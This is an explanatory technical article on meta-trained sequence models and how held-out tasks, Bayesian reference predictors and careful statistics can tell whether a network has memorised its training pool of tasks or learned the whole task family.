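# Memorising a Fixed Pool of Training Tasks or Learning the Whole Task Family: Held-Out Tests for Meta-Trained Sequence Models

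## Task families, training pools and learning from context

Meta-learning trains a machine-learning system on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from a small amount of data. The system is often a sequence model, a neural network that reads a series of items and predicts the next one. The items may be words, states of a machine, or inputs paired with answers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using sequences from many sources. The weights then stay fixed, so the network can learn about a new source only from the sequence it is reading.

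A network can become good at learning from context in two ways. It may acquire a general procedure for inferring from the examples which rule produced them, or it may store the rules that occurred in training and use the examples only to recognise which one is present. The two can be very hard to tell apart on fresh data from the training rules, so researchers draw new rules from the distribution that supplied the training rules and check whether the network can still predict.

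### A running example

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, built a small example that several later studies reuse. A *task* is one input-output rule. Here it is a regression vector w, a list of eight numbers. To make a data point, one draws an input x, also eight numbers, from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), multiplies each entry by the matching entry of w, adds up the products and adds some noise:

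y = w·x + ε, where the noise ε has variance 0.25.

A sequence consists of 16 such pairs, all from the same w. The network has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it.

The *task family* is the full distribution from which tasks come. In this example each entry of w follows a standard normal distribution, so the family contains infinitely many vectors. The *training pool* is a finite sample of M vectors that the experimenters draw from the family before training and keep fixed. For every training sequence they pick one of the M vectors at random and generate new inputs and noise, so they can generate unlimited sequences from only M tasks.

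The same construction works for other kinds of data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, use Markov chains, which generate sequences of symbols where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Their chains have ten states, so a ten-by-ten table of transition probabilities specifies a task. They draw M tables once and keep them fixed. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the tasks in regression, classification and a game of drawing balls from urns as a pool of parameter settings sampled from a true distribution. Classification fits this description a little loosely, because a single sequence mixes several stored item-label pairs. Task families can also be much more varied. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), each task is a computer program and the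 sequence is its output.

The papers use the same letters for different quantities. K is the number of examples in a sequence for Raventós and colleagues and the pool size for Gibson and colleagues. D is the dimension of w in one paper and the pool size in another.

### Meta-training

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out meta-training as a loop of four steps:

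1. Reset the network's memory.
2. Sample a task.
3. Generate one or more sequences from that task.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error on those sequences.

A fixed pool changes only the second step, which now samples from M stored tasks instead of the whole family.

The network makes a prediction at every position, so one regression sequence contains 16 problems with the same w. The *context* for each prediction is the earlier items available to the network, and it grows from no examples at the first prediction to fifteen at the last. *In-context learning* means that predictions improve as the context grows, with the network's weights unchanged. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) use the same criterion to define a learning algorithm as a function that takes a set of examples and a query and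 gives an answer, with answers that improve as the set grows.

For regression, training reduces the *squared error*, (prediction − y)², averaged over the positions in the sequence. Even a predictor given the exact w cannot get its expected error below 0.25, the variance of the noise.

For symbols, the network outputs a probability for each possible next symbol, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the symbol that in fact came next. This is the *log loss*, and its expected value is the *cross-entropy*. A related quantity, the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, measures how far a predicted distribution q lies from a reference distribution p:

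KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero only when they are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Genewein and colleagues show that the gap between a network's expected loss and that of the best predictor that has to infer the task from the sequence is exactly a KL divergence. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how closely a trained network's predictions match an ideal predictor's.

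### Prior and posterior

The best predictor uses the context as Bayesian statistics prescribes. A *prior* assigns a probability to each possible task before any data arrive. The *posterior* is the revised probability of each task given the data. It equals the task's prior probability times the probability of the observed data under that task, rescaled so that the posterior probabilities of all tasks add up to one. The best forecast is the average of the individual tasks' forecasts, weighted by the posterior.

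For example, a task could be a coin with a fixed chance of heads, and the pool could contain two coins, with chances 0.2 and 0.8. Genewein and colleagues use this mixture in their experiments. Before the first flip, the two coins are equally likely. After one head, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8, and after three heads in a row it is about 0.98.

A coin from outside the pool, with a 0.6 chance of heads, might give this two-coin predictor 60 heads in 100 flips. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so the 20 extra heads put the odds at about a trillion to one. The predictor therefore assigns almost all its probability to the 0.8 coin and forecasts heads with probability 0.8. More flips will only raise these odds. After the same 100 flips, a predictor whose prior covers every possible bias evenly would forecast heads with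 probability 0.598.

With natural logarithms, the expected loss per flip is 0.673 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.778 for a forecast of 0.8. The difference, 0.105, is the KL divergence between the true coin and the stored one. A forecast of 0.5, which uses no data, has an expected loss of 0.693, so on this coin the memorising predictor does worse after 100 flips than a predictor that ignores them.

The two-coin predictor's reasoning is sound, but its prior is wrong. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly describe memorising and generalising predictors as Bayesian predictors with different priors, where the memorising predictor's prior is limited to the pool and the generalising predictor's is spread over the family.

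Meta-training produces such predictors without anyone writing down Bayes' rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes the Bayesian update as amortised, meaning that training computes it in advance and the trained network carries it out in its memory state. The result holds for a network that is flexible enough and fully trained, and real networks may fail to meet either condition.

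### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models, although Genewein and colleagues also meta-train an older recurrent design, the LSTM. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the sequence and updates these vectors layer by layer. Researchers call these vectors the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that all the layers read from and add to, but that does no processing itself.

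One of the two blocks in each layer, *attention*, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to sum the values, applies a linear map and adds the result to the residual stream. In the regression experiments, a mask hides all later positions so that no prediction can use the answer it is supposed to give.

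The *feed-forward block*, or *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a whole layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as two additions:

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

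The final state is therefore the original input plus the sum of the blocks' outputs, so a researcher can remove or replace one block's contribution and measure how the prediction changes. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving stored facts. This division is rough, so researchers need to check in each network whether the MLPs store memorised tasks and the attention heads carry out general procedures.

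### Three kinds of new data

"New data" can mean three things for a meta-trained network.

*New sequences from seen tasks* use a vector w from the pool, so their rule is one used in training, but their inputs and noise are new.

*Held-out tasks* are new draws from the family, each with a w sampled from the same normal distribution. Because that distribution is continuous, the probability that a new w exactly matches a vector in the pool is zero.

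*Out-of-family tasks* are tasks that the family would never or almost never produce. Vectors in the running example are typically about 2.8 long, so a vector of length 100 would qualify. A nonlinear rule would also qualify.

A model that succeeds on held-out tasks from its training family may still fail on tasks outside that family. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on regression tasks whose weight vectors came from a cap on a sphere. Some networks handled new vectors from the cap well but failed on vectors from the rest of the sphere.

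The usual labels do not make this difference clear. Wurgaft and colleagues call held-out tasks "out-of-distribution" because they are outside the training pool, while Goddard and colleagues keep that term for tasks outside the family. A claim that a network generalises out of distribution may rest on either test, so readers have to check how the test tasks were sampled. "Unseen" is also ambiguous. Kirsch and colleagues make tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by applying a random linear projection to the images and shuffling the labels. They test on new projections of the same digits and also on pictures of clothing, which differ much more from the training tasks.

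### Why ordinary validation misses the difference

Ordinary validation scores a model on held-out data of the same kind as its training data. For a model trained on a fixed pool of tasks, this means new sequences from tasks in that pool. Raventós and colleagues call the error on these sequences the test error, and report the error on new tasks separately.

In the extreme case, the pool contains a single vector, w. A network that has stored w can ignore the context and always answer w·x. Its validation error is 0.25 from the first item onwards, the lowest any predictor can achieve, even though it has learned nothing about regression beyond one set of coefficients. On held-out tasks its expected squared error is 16.25, compared with 8.25 for always answering zero.

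With 64 vectors in the pool, the network does have to read the context, but a few examples will nearly always single out the right vector. For a given input, the answers of two pool vectors differ by about 4 (root mean square), while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The error therefore drops steeply along the sequence, as it would for a network that had learned the whole task family, so a falling error curve on seen tasks is not evidence of general learning. Kirsch and colleagues use the term *task identification* for cases where predictions improve with more examples, but only on tasks very similar to those in training.

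Validation can even rank the memorising predictor above the one that generalises. A predictor that allows for every possible w must estimate eight unknown numbers, so it needs roughly eight examples before its error is low. Fewer examples are enough to pick one vector out of 64. Gibson and colleagues note that for Markov chains, too, identification needs a shorter sequence to predict well than generalisation does. The memorising predictor achieves the lowest possible loss on fresh data from the pool, so anyone who selects networks by that loss will, other things being equal, choose the one that memorises.

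The training objective also favours memorising the pool, since it depends only on how well the network predicts on the pool's tasks. In this setting, a network that solves held-out tasks well has not fully minimised its training loss. Raventós and colleagues nevertheless found that transformers solve held-out tasks well when the pool is large enough.

### Storing tasks without storing sequences

In this setting, a network memorises the tasks in the pool without storing its training examples or showing the usual symptom of memorisation, a training error well below the validation error. In their standard runs, Raventós and colleagues train for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 newly generated sequences, or 128 million sequences in total. With a pool of 64 tasks, that is two million different sequences per task. Because every sequence is new, training error and validation error on seen tasks estimate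 the same quantity, and no gap opens between them however thoroughly the network has memorised the pool.

The network is too small to store its training sequences, but it could store the 64 pool vectors, which amount to 512 numbers. Each sequence contains 16 pairs of nine numbers each, so the whole training run comes to about 18 billion numbers. The network has eight layers of width 128, which at the standard proportions means roughly 1.6 million weights. Gibson and colleagues make the same point about their chains, writing that the network can identify the source and retrieve its transition probabilities "even if the network never encounters the same sequence during training".

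The pool can be thought of as a dataset in which each of the M tasks is one data point. Generating more sequences from the same tasks does not enlarge this dataset. A network can overfit it while still generalising well to new inputs and noise.

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) made this distinction in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, before the work on transformers. One of their examples is a network that must report how far a pictured object has turned from its standard pose. With few objects in training, the network can recognise each one and recall its standard pose. It then handles new pictures of those objects but fails on a new object. Another example is a system that suggests prescriptions, with each patient as a separate task. It could learn to recognise the patients in its training set and ignore their medical histories, and would then adapt badly to a new patient.

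In both examples the network can identify the task from the query alone, so it can ignore the context. Yin and colleagues describe the common precaution of designing tasks so that no single rule solves them all, for instance by shuffling the labels in a classification problem. This forces the network to use its context, but does not force it to learn how to solve new tasks from context. The regression pool already meets the condition, since an input x carries no information about w, yet a network can still use its examples only to look up one of the M stored vectors.

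## Choosing held-out tasks and measuring learning on them

Held-out tasks expose a network that has memorised its pool only if they really are absent from the pool and numerous enough to give a reliable average. Four steps build such a test:

1. Draw M tasks from the family before training and save them as the frozen pool.
2. Draw two further sets from the same sampler, one for validation and one for the final test.
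3. Check both sets for tasks that are already in the pool.
4. Repeat the whole experiment with several independently drawn pools.

The saved pool has to include everything that defines a task. For their image tasks, Kirsch and colleagues draw M projections and M label orders at the start and keep both fixed. If their code drew a new label order each time it loaded a dataset, the network would train on far more than M tasks, and readers would mistake the effect of a large pool for that of a small one.

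Researchers use validation tasks to make every choice about training, such as the learning rate or when to stop, and use test tasks only once, at the end. If they try many settings and report the best score on the same tasks they used to choose the setting, that score is partly due to luck.

Splitting the data within each task into training and test inputs also helps. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) does this for parity problems, in which the network must determine whether a hidden subset of a ten-bit string contains an odd number of ones. Transformers were trained on half of the 1,024 possible strings and tested on the other half, using the same tasks. Unless they wrote out intermediate steps, they performed poorly even on this easier test as the number of tasks grew. With only a held-out-task test, researchers could have blamed the new tasks for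 a failure that new inputs were enough to cause. Kirsch and colleagues take all their test images from the test split of the image dataset, for both seen and held-out tasks, so a gap between the two scores comes from the tasks.

### Overlap between the pool and the test

In a family with finitely many tasks, a newly drawn test task may already be in the training pool. Suppose each task assigns the labels 1, 2 and 3 to three classes, which can be done in only six ways. A pool of 8 random draws contains any given assignment with probability 1 − (5/6)⁸, or about 77%. Roughly three in four of the supposedly held-out tasks would then be tasks the network had trained on, and a network that had only memorised the pool would pass most of the test.

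Discarding the matches does not help much here. It leaves an average of 1.4 assignments to test on, and about one pool in nine contains all six. A larger family solves the problem, because ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments and a pool of 8,192 contains any given one with a probability of about 0.2%. The check should compare the rules themselves, because different parameters can describe the same rule. For example, a sine wave stays the same when its phase shifts by a full turn.

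In a continuous family, a test task has zero probability of exactly matching a training task, but a near match can also let a model score well from memory. In one experiment by Yin and colleagues, the pool contains sine waves with 20 amplitudes, spaced about 0.2 apart between 0.1 and 4. The test amplitudes come from the same range, so each lies within about 0.1 of a training amplitude. A predictor that identified the nearest training amplitude and used it in place of the true one would add only about 0.002 to the squared error, on top of the 0.01 that comes from noise. A good score on such tasks would be weak evidence that a model can learn new amplitudes.

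The regression example is much safer because the nearest of 64 stored vectors is typically a distance of about 2 from a new vector, which adds about 4 to the squared error. The difference depends on how densely the pool fills the family, so it is worth measuring the distance from each test task to its nearest neighbour in the pool.

These checks all require a list of the training tasks. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) points out that, for pretrained language models, the overlap between training and evaluation data is often difficult to quantify.

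### How many held-out tasks to draw

A held-out score is an average over tasks and over the sequences within each task. Both vary, and extra sequences reduce only one kind of variation. With T tasks and n sequences per task, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is

√(σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(T·n)),

where σ_b is the standard deviation between the tasks' true average scores and σ_w is the standard deviation between sequences of the same task.

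Suppose σ_b = 0.2, σ_w = 1, and the budget allows 10,000 test sequences. Ten tasks with 1,000 sequences each give a standard error of √(0.004 + 0.0001), or about 0.064. A thousand tasks with 10 sequences each give √(0.00004 + 0.0001), or about 0.012, which is about a fifth as large. With only ten tasks, the error cannot fall below 0.063, however many sequences are used.

The usual formula for independent observations gives about 0.010 in both cases. This is six times too small for the ten-task design, so researchers should compute the standard error from the task averages. Where tasks take almost no effort to generate, the simplest design is to use a new task for every test sequence.

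A small training pool has a similar limitation. Yin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected error on new tasks, which holds with high probability. It equals the average training error plus a penalty, and the penalty contains the factor

√(1/(2(n − 1))) + √(1/(2(M − 1))),

where M is the number of training tasks and n is now the number of validation examples per task. More examples per task shrink the first term and leave the second as it is. With 50 tasks, the second term stays at about 0.10 however much data each task supplies. The result is only a bound, so actual errors may be much lower, but it separates the two sources of error in the same way as the standard error does.

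The standard error also describes only one trained network. Training on another pool, or from different starting weights, can produce a network that behaves quite differently, so a careful study trains on several pools and from several sets of starting weights on each pool. It should report the result of each run as well as the average, because if half of the runs memorise and half generalise, the average doesn't describe any of them.

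### Tasks that let a network ignore its context

Even with a clean split, a network can ignore its context if the query alone identifies the task. Using a set of tasks that no single function can solve prevents this. Yin and colleagues call such tasks *mutually exclusive*. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, give a simple example in which one task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another reverses the labels. The correct label for a picture of a dog could then be 0 or 1, so the network has to use the labelled examples. If the second task instead labelled horses 0 and cows 1, one function could label all four animals and the network could ignore the examples.

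Yin and colleagues define *complete memorisation* as the case where

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0.

Here D is the context, x the query, θ the network's weights and ŷ its prediction. The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that changing the context would leave the prediction unchanged. This is a cruder failure than looking up a stored regression vector, because the lookup does depend on the context.

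Their 2019 experiments use two kinds of meta-learner. *Model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML) changes the weights for each task by taking a few steps of gradient descent on the context examples. A *conditional neural process* (CNP) compresses the context into a summary vector and keeps its weights fixed, so it is more like an in-context learner than MAML is.

In the sine-wave experiment, the input includes a code for the amplitude, so a network can recall each curve without any context. At test time the amplitude is new and the code is random. The CNP relied on the code and had a squared error of about 0.9, compared with about 0.1 for a version with the remedy described below. This test is harsher than an ordinary held-out task because the random code misleads the network.

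The researchers trained models to judge how far an object has turned, using 50 objects for training and 15 others for testing, with the angle on a scale from 0 to 10. The CNP had a mean squared error of 8.48 on the new objects. If the angles are evenly spread, always answering 5 would give an error of about 8.3, so the CNP had learned nothing it could use on a new object. MAML did somewhat better, at 5.39. Runs that memorised the objects also reached a lower training error than runs that used the context, so memorisation could not be detected from the training loss. However, the averages cover only 15 test objects, and the standard deviations come from repeated training runs.

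The clearest evidence comes from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. The network had to tell 20 characters apart after one example of each, and every training character kept the same label in all tasks. MAML reached 7.8% accuracy on new characters, compared with 5% for guessing. Yin and colleagues found that it reached 99.2% on the training tasks before using any examples. A researcher can run this check on almost any meta-learner. High accuracy on seen tasks without context means that the model can answer from the query alone.

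### Remedies for ignored context

Yin and colleagues' remedy limits how much the weights can store. They replace each affected weight with a normal distribution, whose mean and variance the network learns, and minimise

prediction loss + β · KL(q(θ)‖r(θ)),

where q is the learned distribution of the weights and r is a standard normal distribution. Storing information about particular tasks moves q away from r and raises the penalty, while reading the same information from the context costs nothing. The penalty therefore covers only weights that do not take part in adapting to a task. If β is too small the network still memorises, and if it is too large the network cannot store what it needs for any task.

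With this penalty, the error on new objects fell to 2.89 for the CNP and 2.26 for MAML, and accuracy on new Omniglot characters rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. Accuracy on the training characters without context fell to 5.0%, the rate expected from guessing. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, reduced the CNP's error only to 6.86.

Rajendran and colleagues changed the tasks instead. They apply the same random change to the labels of the context and the query, so that the network has to infer the change from the context before it can answer. In a problem with five classes the change can be a shuffling of the label numbers. For a numerical target it can be a random offset ε that they add to every answer in the task. Under the condition that the input and the new label together determine the old label and the offset, they prove that

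H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Y′ is the changed label. Four equally likely offsets, for instance, add two bits of uncertainty that only the context can remove.

They tested shuffling with MAML on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with five classes per task and one example of each. With fixed groups of classes and fixed labels, MAML reached 30.2% accuracy on the test classes. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised this to 42.7%, and also forming new groups raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain thus came from shuffling the labels, which made the context necessary, and the rest from the greater variety of tasks. Two nearest-neighbour methods, which don't use label numbers, gained 5 to 6 points from new groups and nothing from shuffling labels.

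These experiments also qualify the earlier ones. Removing weight decay from MAML cut its error on new objects from 5.39 to 3.74, about half of the improvement that Yin and colleagues had obtained with their penalty. Adding random offsets then cut it to 2.34. On Omniglot, Rajendran and colleagues reached 98% accuracy even with fixed labels, so fixed labels allow memorisation but do not always cause it. They used five characters per task and early stopping, whereas Yin and colleagues had used 20 characters, so it is unclear whether the easier problem or the choice of stopping point made the difference.

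A network can use its context and still do badly on new tasks. Rajendran and colleagues call this *learner overfitting*. Accuracy on the training tasks rises once the network has seen the examples, but accuracy on new tasks stays low. Two of their Mini-ImageNet runs differed only in the random seed, yet one ignored its context and the other showed learner overfitting. Looking up a stored regression vector is also a case of learner overfitting. In a study of pool size, random labels have to be part of the frozen pool, because each new change of labels creates a new task.

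The direct follow-ups are less convincing. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) adds a penalty that pushes the network's task-specific parameters apart, since these become nearly identical when MAML memorises. Accuracy on new Omniglot characters rose from 22.5% to 58.4% in the best of six settings, but the other five gave between 24.2% and 41.9%, with standard deviations of 17 to 25 points. A companion experiment with a recurrent network left only 23 of the 1,623 characters for testing.

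*Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma, 2024) adds random noise to MAML's gradients and reports 82.4% on Omniglot, close to the result of Yin and colleagues. Its tables are hard to trust because 82.36 appears for three variants on Omniglot and again for the same three on an unrelated robotics dataset. The paper also proposes a feedback method that computes the gradient on a test task and then retrains the network, giving more weight to training tasks with similar gradients. This may improve performance on the test task, but that task is no longer held out because it has influenced training.

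### Reading performance against the number of examples

Plotting accuracy or loss at each position against the number of context examples, with separate curves for seen and held-out tasks, is more informative than averaging over the whole sequence. The start of each curve reflects what the network learned in training, and the slope shows how much it gains from the context. A curve from one sequence is noisy, so researchers average over many. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), which applies the method to language models, averages the loss on the next example over 500 random orderings of the data. When the labels were permuted, the models began below chance because their training favoured the usual labels.

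Kirsch and colleagues classify networks by whether they improve with more examples and whether they perform well on new tasks. This gives four types:

| Type | On seen tasks | On new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | Accurate from the first prediction | Poor |
| Task identification | Improves with more examples | No improvement, except on tasks very similar to those in training |
| Zero-shot generalisation | Accurate from the first prediction | Accurate from the first prediction |
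| General-purpose learning | Improves with more examples | Improves with more examples, even on very different tasks |

In the regression example with many stored vectors, no network can be accurate from its first prediction, so task identification and some form of learning are the only successful types left. The table has no row for a network that learns its whole task family and nothing outside it. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) treats generalisation from the training functions to their whole family separately from generalisation to other kinds of problem.

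Kirsch and colleagues summarise a curve in one number by subtracting the accuracy of the first prediction from that of the last. A network whose accuracy rises from 10% to 70% along the sequence scores 60 points. The accuracies should be reported with the score, because a perfect memoriser, a perfect zero-shot generaliser and a network that guesses throughout can all score zero.

### Randomly transformed MNIST

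The main experiments of Kirsch and colleagues (2022) are early results with small transformers, by default four layers of width 256. For each task, the researchers multiply every MNIST image, written as a list of N pixel values, by a random N-by-N matrix whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/N, and assign the ten labels to the digits at random. The matrix makes the images unrecognisable to humans, but images of the same digit still resemble one another. A sequence contains 100 images, and the network predicts each image's label from the earlier images and their labels.

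Random labels do not make a small pool of tasks mutually exclusive. Each task has its own matrix, so the scrambled image can reveal which task it comes from, and a single function can recognise the matrix and apply that task's stored labels. In a control experiment, the researchers trained a plain multi-layer perceptron on one image at a time, without context. The number of tasks it could fit grew linearly with its size, but it failed on new tasks.

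With transformers, the researchers measured how much accuracy rose from the first image in a sequence to the last on seen tasks, on new transformations of the same images, and on transformations of a different dataset. Three phases appeared as the pool of training tasks grew. With few tasks, accuracy did not rise along the sequence on any of the three, because the network had memorised every training task and recognised it from the first image. With more tasks, accuracy rose only on seen tasks, which is task identification. With more tasks still, it rose on all three.

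The last transition required at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a sufficiently large network. This threshold depends on the set-up. In an experiment with a smaller network and 32 random seeds for each pool size, some runs began to generalise at about 6,000 tasks. In another experiment, a network trained on 16,384 tasks still memorised. Near the transition, the runs in the 32-seed experiment fell into two clusters, one memorising and one generalising, with almost none in between. The transition for regression is studied in separate papers and occurs at quite different pool sizes.

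### Transfer to other image datasets

Kirsch and colleagues also took networks trained on transformed MNIST digits and tested them on transformed images from other collections. These are out-of-family tasks, although the random matrices and labels come from the same distributions as in training. The table gives the accuracy on the hundredth image, after 99 labelled examples; guessing would give 10%.

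| Test images | Meta-trained transformer | Meta-trained LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| Random images with random labels | 100% | 58.7% | 100% |

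The transformer trained on digits had clearly learned more than a set of stored digit tasks, since it did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing. The transformer trained on clothing did worse on digits than the one trained on digits. The perfect score on random data is less impressive because each of these datasets has only ten images. By the hundredth prediction, the image has almost certainly appeared before, and the network can copy its label.

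The comparison with gradient descent somewhat favours the transformer. The baseline is a classifier without hidden layers that updates once per example, with settings tuned on MNIST. VSML, an earlier meta-learner with useful symmetries built into its architecture, matched or beat the transformer on every dataset, with 79.0% on MNIST and 68.5% on clothing. Each figure for the transformer is based on 768 predictions (three training runs, 16 tasks per dataset and 16 sequences per task). Even if these were independent, the standard error at 62% accuracy would be about 1.8 points.

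The transformer barely beat guessing on photographs. When the researchers passed the images through a network pretrained on ordinary photographs before giving them to the transformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%. Better inputs can therefore raise a held-out score without any change in the training tasks, so two networks' scores are comparable only if both networks receive the same inputs.

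The LSTM's weak result suggests that memory can also limit learning on held-out tasks. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the size of the memory available during a sequence predicted performance better than the number of weights. A transformer can refer back to every earlier position, whereas an LSTM must compress the whole context into a fixed-size state. An LSTM may therefore fail on held-out tasks because it cannot hold enough examples, even if it was trained on a large pool of tasks. *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied random projections to agents that learn from rewards.

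### Networks that have learned neither

Large pools bring a different problem, a long stall in training. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a network on 65,536 transformed versions of Fashion-MNIST, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this *loss plateau*, the network picked up small biases in the training data, and its loss on new tasks rose slightly. After the drop, it could learn new tasks from context.

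A low score on held-out tasks is evidence of memorisation only if the score on seen tasks is high. A network whose training stops on the plateau also fails on held-out tasks, but it has not memorised the pool. It does badly on seen tasks too and improves little along the sequence. Kirsch and colleagues therefore classify their networks after 50,000 steps as memorising, generalising or still on the plateau. They add that networks still on the plateau might move to either of the other groups with more training.

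The plateau can also distort a comparison between pool sizes. It grows longer with more tasks, so with a fixed number of training steps a larger pool can give a worse held-out score than a smaller one. Larger batches shorten the plateau, as does changing the optimiser so that very small gradients have more effect. The researchers removed it altogether by using one fixed order of labels for part of every batch. The network memorised this easy part first and then learned the general procedure.

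They found no such late change in networks that had memorised a pool of 1,024 or 16,384 tasks. Stronger weight decay, which can cause late generalisation in other settings, made no difference.

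## Comparing the model with an ideal memoriser and an ideal generaliser

A network can score well on held-out tasks from memory alone if the pool is dense enough, as with the closely spaced sine waves. Suppose the running example had one dimension instead of eight, so that each task was a single slope drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the pool contained 1,000 slopes. Sixteen examples determine a slope only to within about 0.12, so dozens of stored slopes would fit the examples about equally well. Someone who knew only the pool would average those slopes and get nearly the same answer as someone who knew the whole family.

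In eight dimensions, a pool needs about five million vectors before one is likely to lie within 0.5 of a typical new vector, so answering from memory works much less well than in lower dimensions. Raventós and colleagues calculated that, for a pool of about a million vectors, the gap between an ideal memoriser and an ideal generaliser grew considerably as they raised the dimension.

A held-out score is hard to interpret without knowing how well an ideal memoriser would do and what the lowest achievable error is. At the first position of a held-out regression sequence, even the best predictor has an expected squared error of 8.25, because it has no examples yet. Researchers therefore run the memorising predictor, whose prior is the pool, and the generalising predictor, whose prior is the whole family, on the same test sequences as the network. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which compares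 transformers with Bayesian predictors on sequences of symbols, uses the Bayesian predictor as a reference for testing a network and does not assume that the network behaves like it. Using the same sequences also reduces noise in the comparison, since an unusually hard sequence tends to raise all the predictors' errors.

### Deriving the two predictors for regression

For any prediction f of the next answer y, the expected squared error given the context is

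E[(f − y)² | context] = Var(y | context) + (f − E[y | context])².

The first term does not depend on f, so the best prediction is the expected value of y given the context. Because the noise has mean zero, this value is ŵ·x, where ŵ is the posterior mean of the regression vector. Both ideal predictors have this form and differ only in the prior used to compute ŵ.

The examples enter through the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under a given w. With normal noise of variance σ², it is proportional to

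exp(−SSE(w) / 2σ²), where SSE(w) = Σ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)²

is the sum of squared errors that w would make on the examples so far.

The memorising predictor gives each of the M pool vectors a prior probability of 1/M. The posterior probability of a pool vector w⁽ⁱ⁾ is then its likelihood divided by the sum of all M likelihoods, and the posterior mean is

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ = exp(−SSE(w⁽ⁱ⁾) / 2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−SSE(w⁽ˡ⁾) / 2σ²).

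Raventós and colleagues call this the *discrete minimum mean squared error* estimator, or dMMSE. Before the first example, all the weights are equal, so ŵ is the plain average of the pool. With 64 vectors in eight dimensions, its length is about 0.35.

The generalising predictor uses the family's own distribution as its prior, and the standard normal density is proportional to exp(−w·w / 2). Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a posterior density proportional to

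exp(−½ [SSE(w)/σ² + w·w]).

The expression in brackets is quadratic in w, so the posterior is itself a normal distribution, and its mean is the w that makes the brackets smallest. Let X be the matrix with one example input per row and y the list of answers. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + σ²I)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

This is *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. The penalty here is exactly the noise variance, because the prior has variance 1. For a normal prior with mean μ and covariance Σ, *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general form

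ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ (Xᵀy + σ²Σ⁻¹μ).

An experimenter who draws the regression vectors with variance 4 has to divide the penalty by four for the generaliser to be ideal. Experimenters can also easily confuse σ with σ². The appendix to the paper by Raventós and colleagues lists noise variances of 0.5 to 1 for problems of 8 to 32 dimensions, but these values are standard deviations, since the variance in eight dimensions is 0.25.

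Expanding the squares in the dMMSE weights shows that the weights depend on the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, the same two quantities that ridge uses. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* uses this fact. Because the two predictors share these quantities, finding them inside a network would not reveal whether it computes dMMSE or ridge.

### A pool of two slopes

Suppose the pool contains only the slopes +1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. A held-out task has slope 0.3, and its first example is x = 1, y = 0.3.

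The slope +1 misses this example by 0.7 and the slope −1 misses it by 1.3. Their likelihoods are proportional to exp(−0.49/0.5) = 0.375 and exp(−1.69/0.5) = 0.034, which normalise to weights of 0.917 and 0.083. The memorising predictor's estimate is therefore 0.917 − 0.083 = 0.834, while ridge regression gives 0.3/(1 + 0.25) = 0.24.

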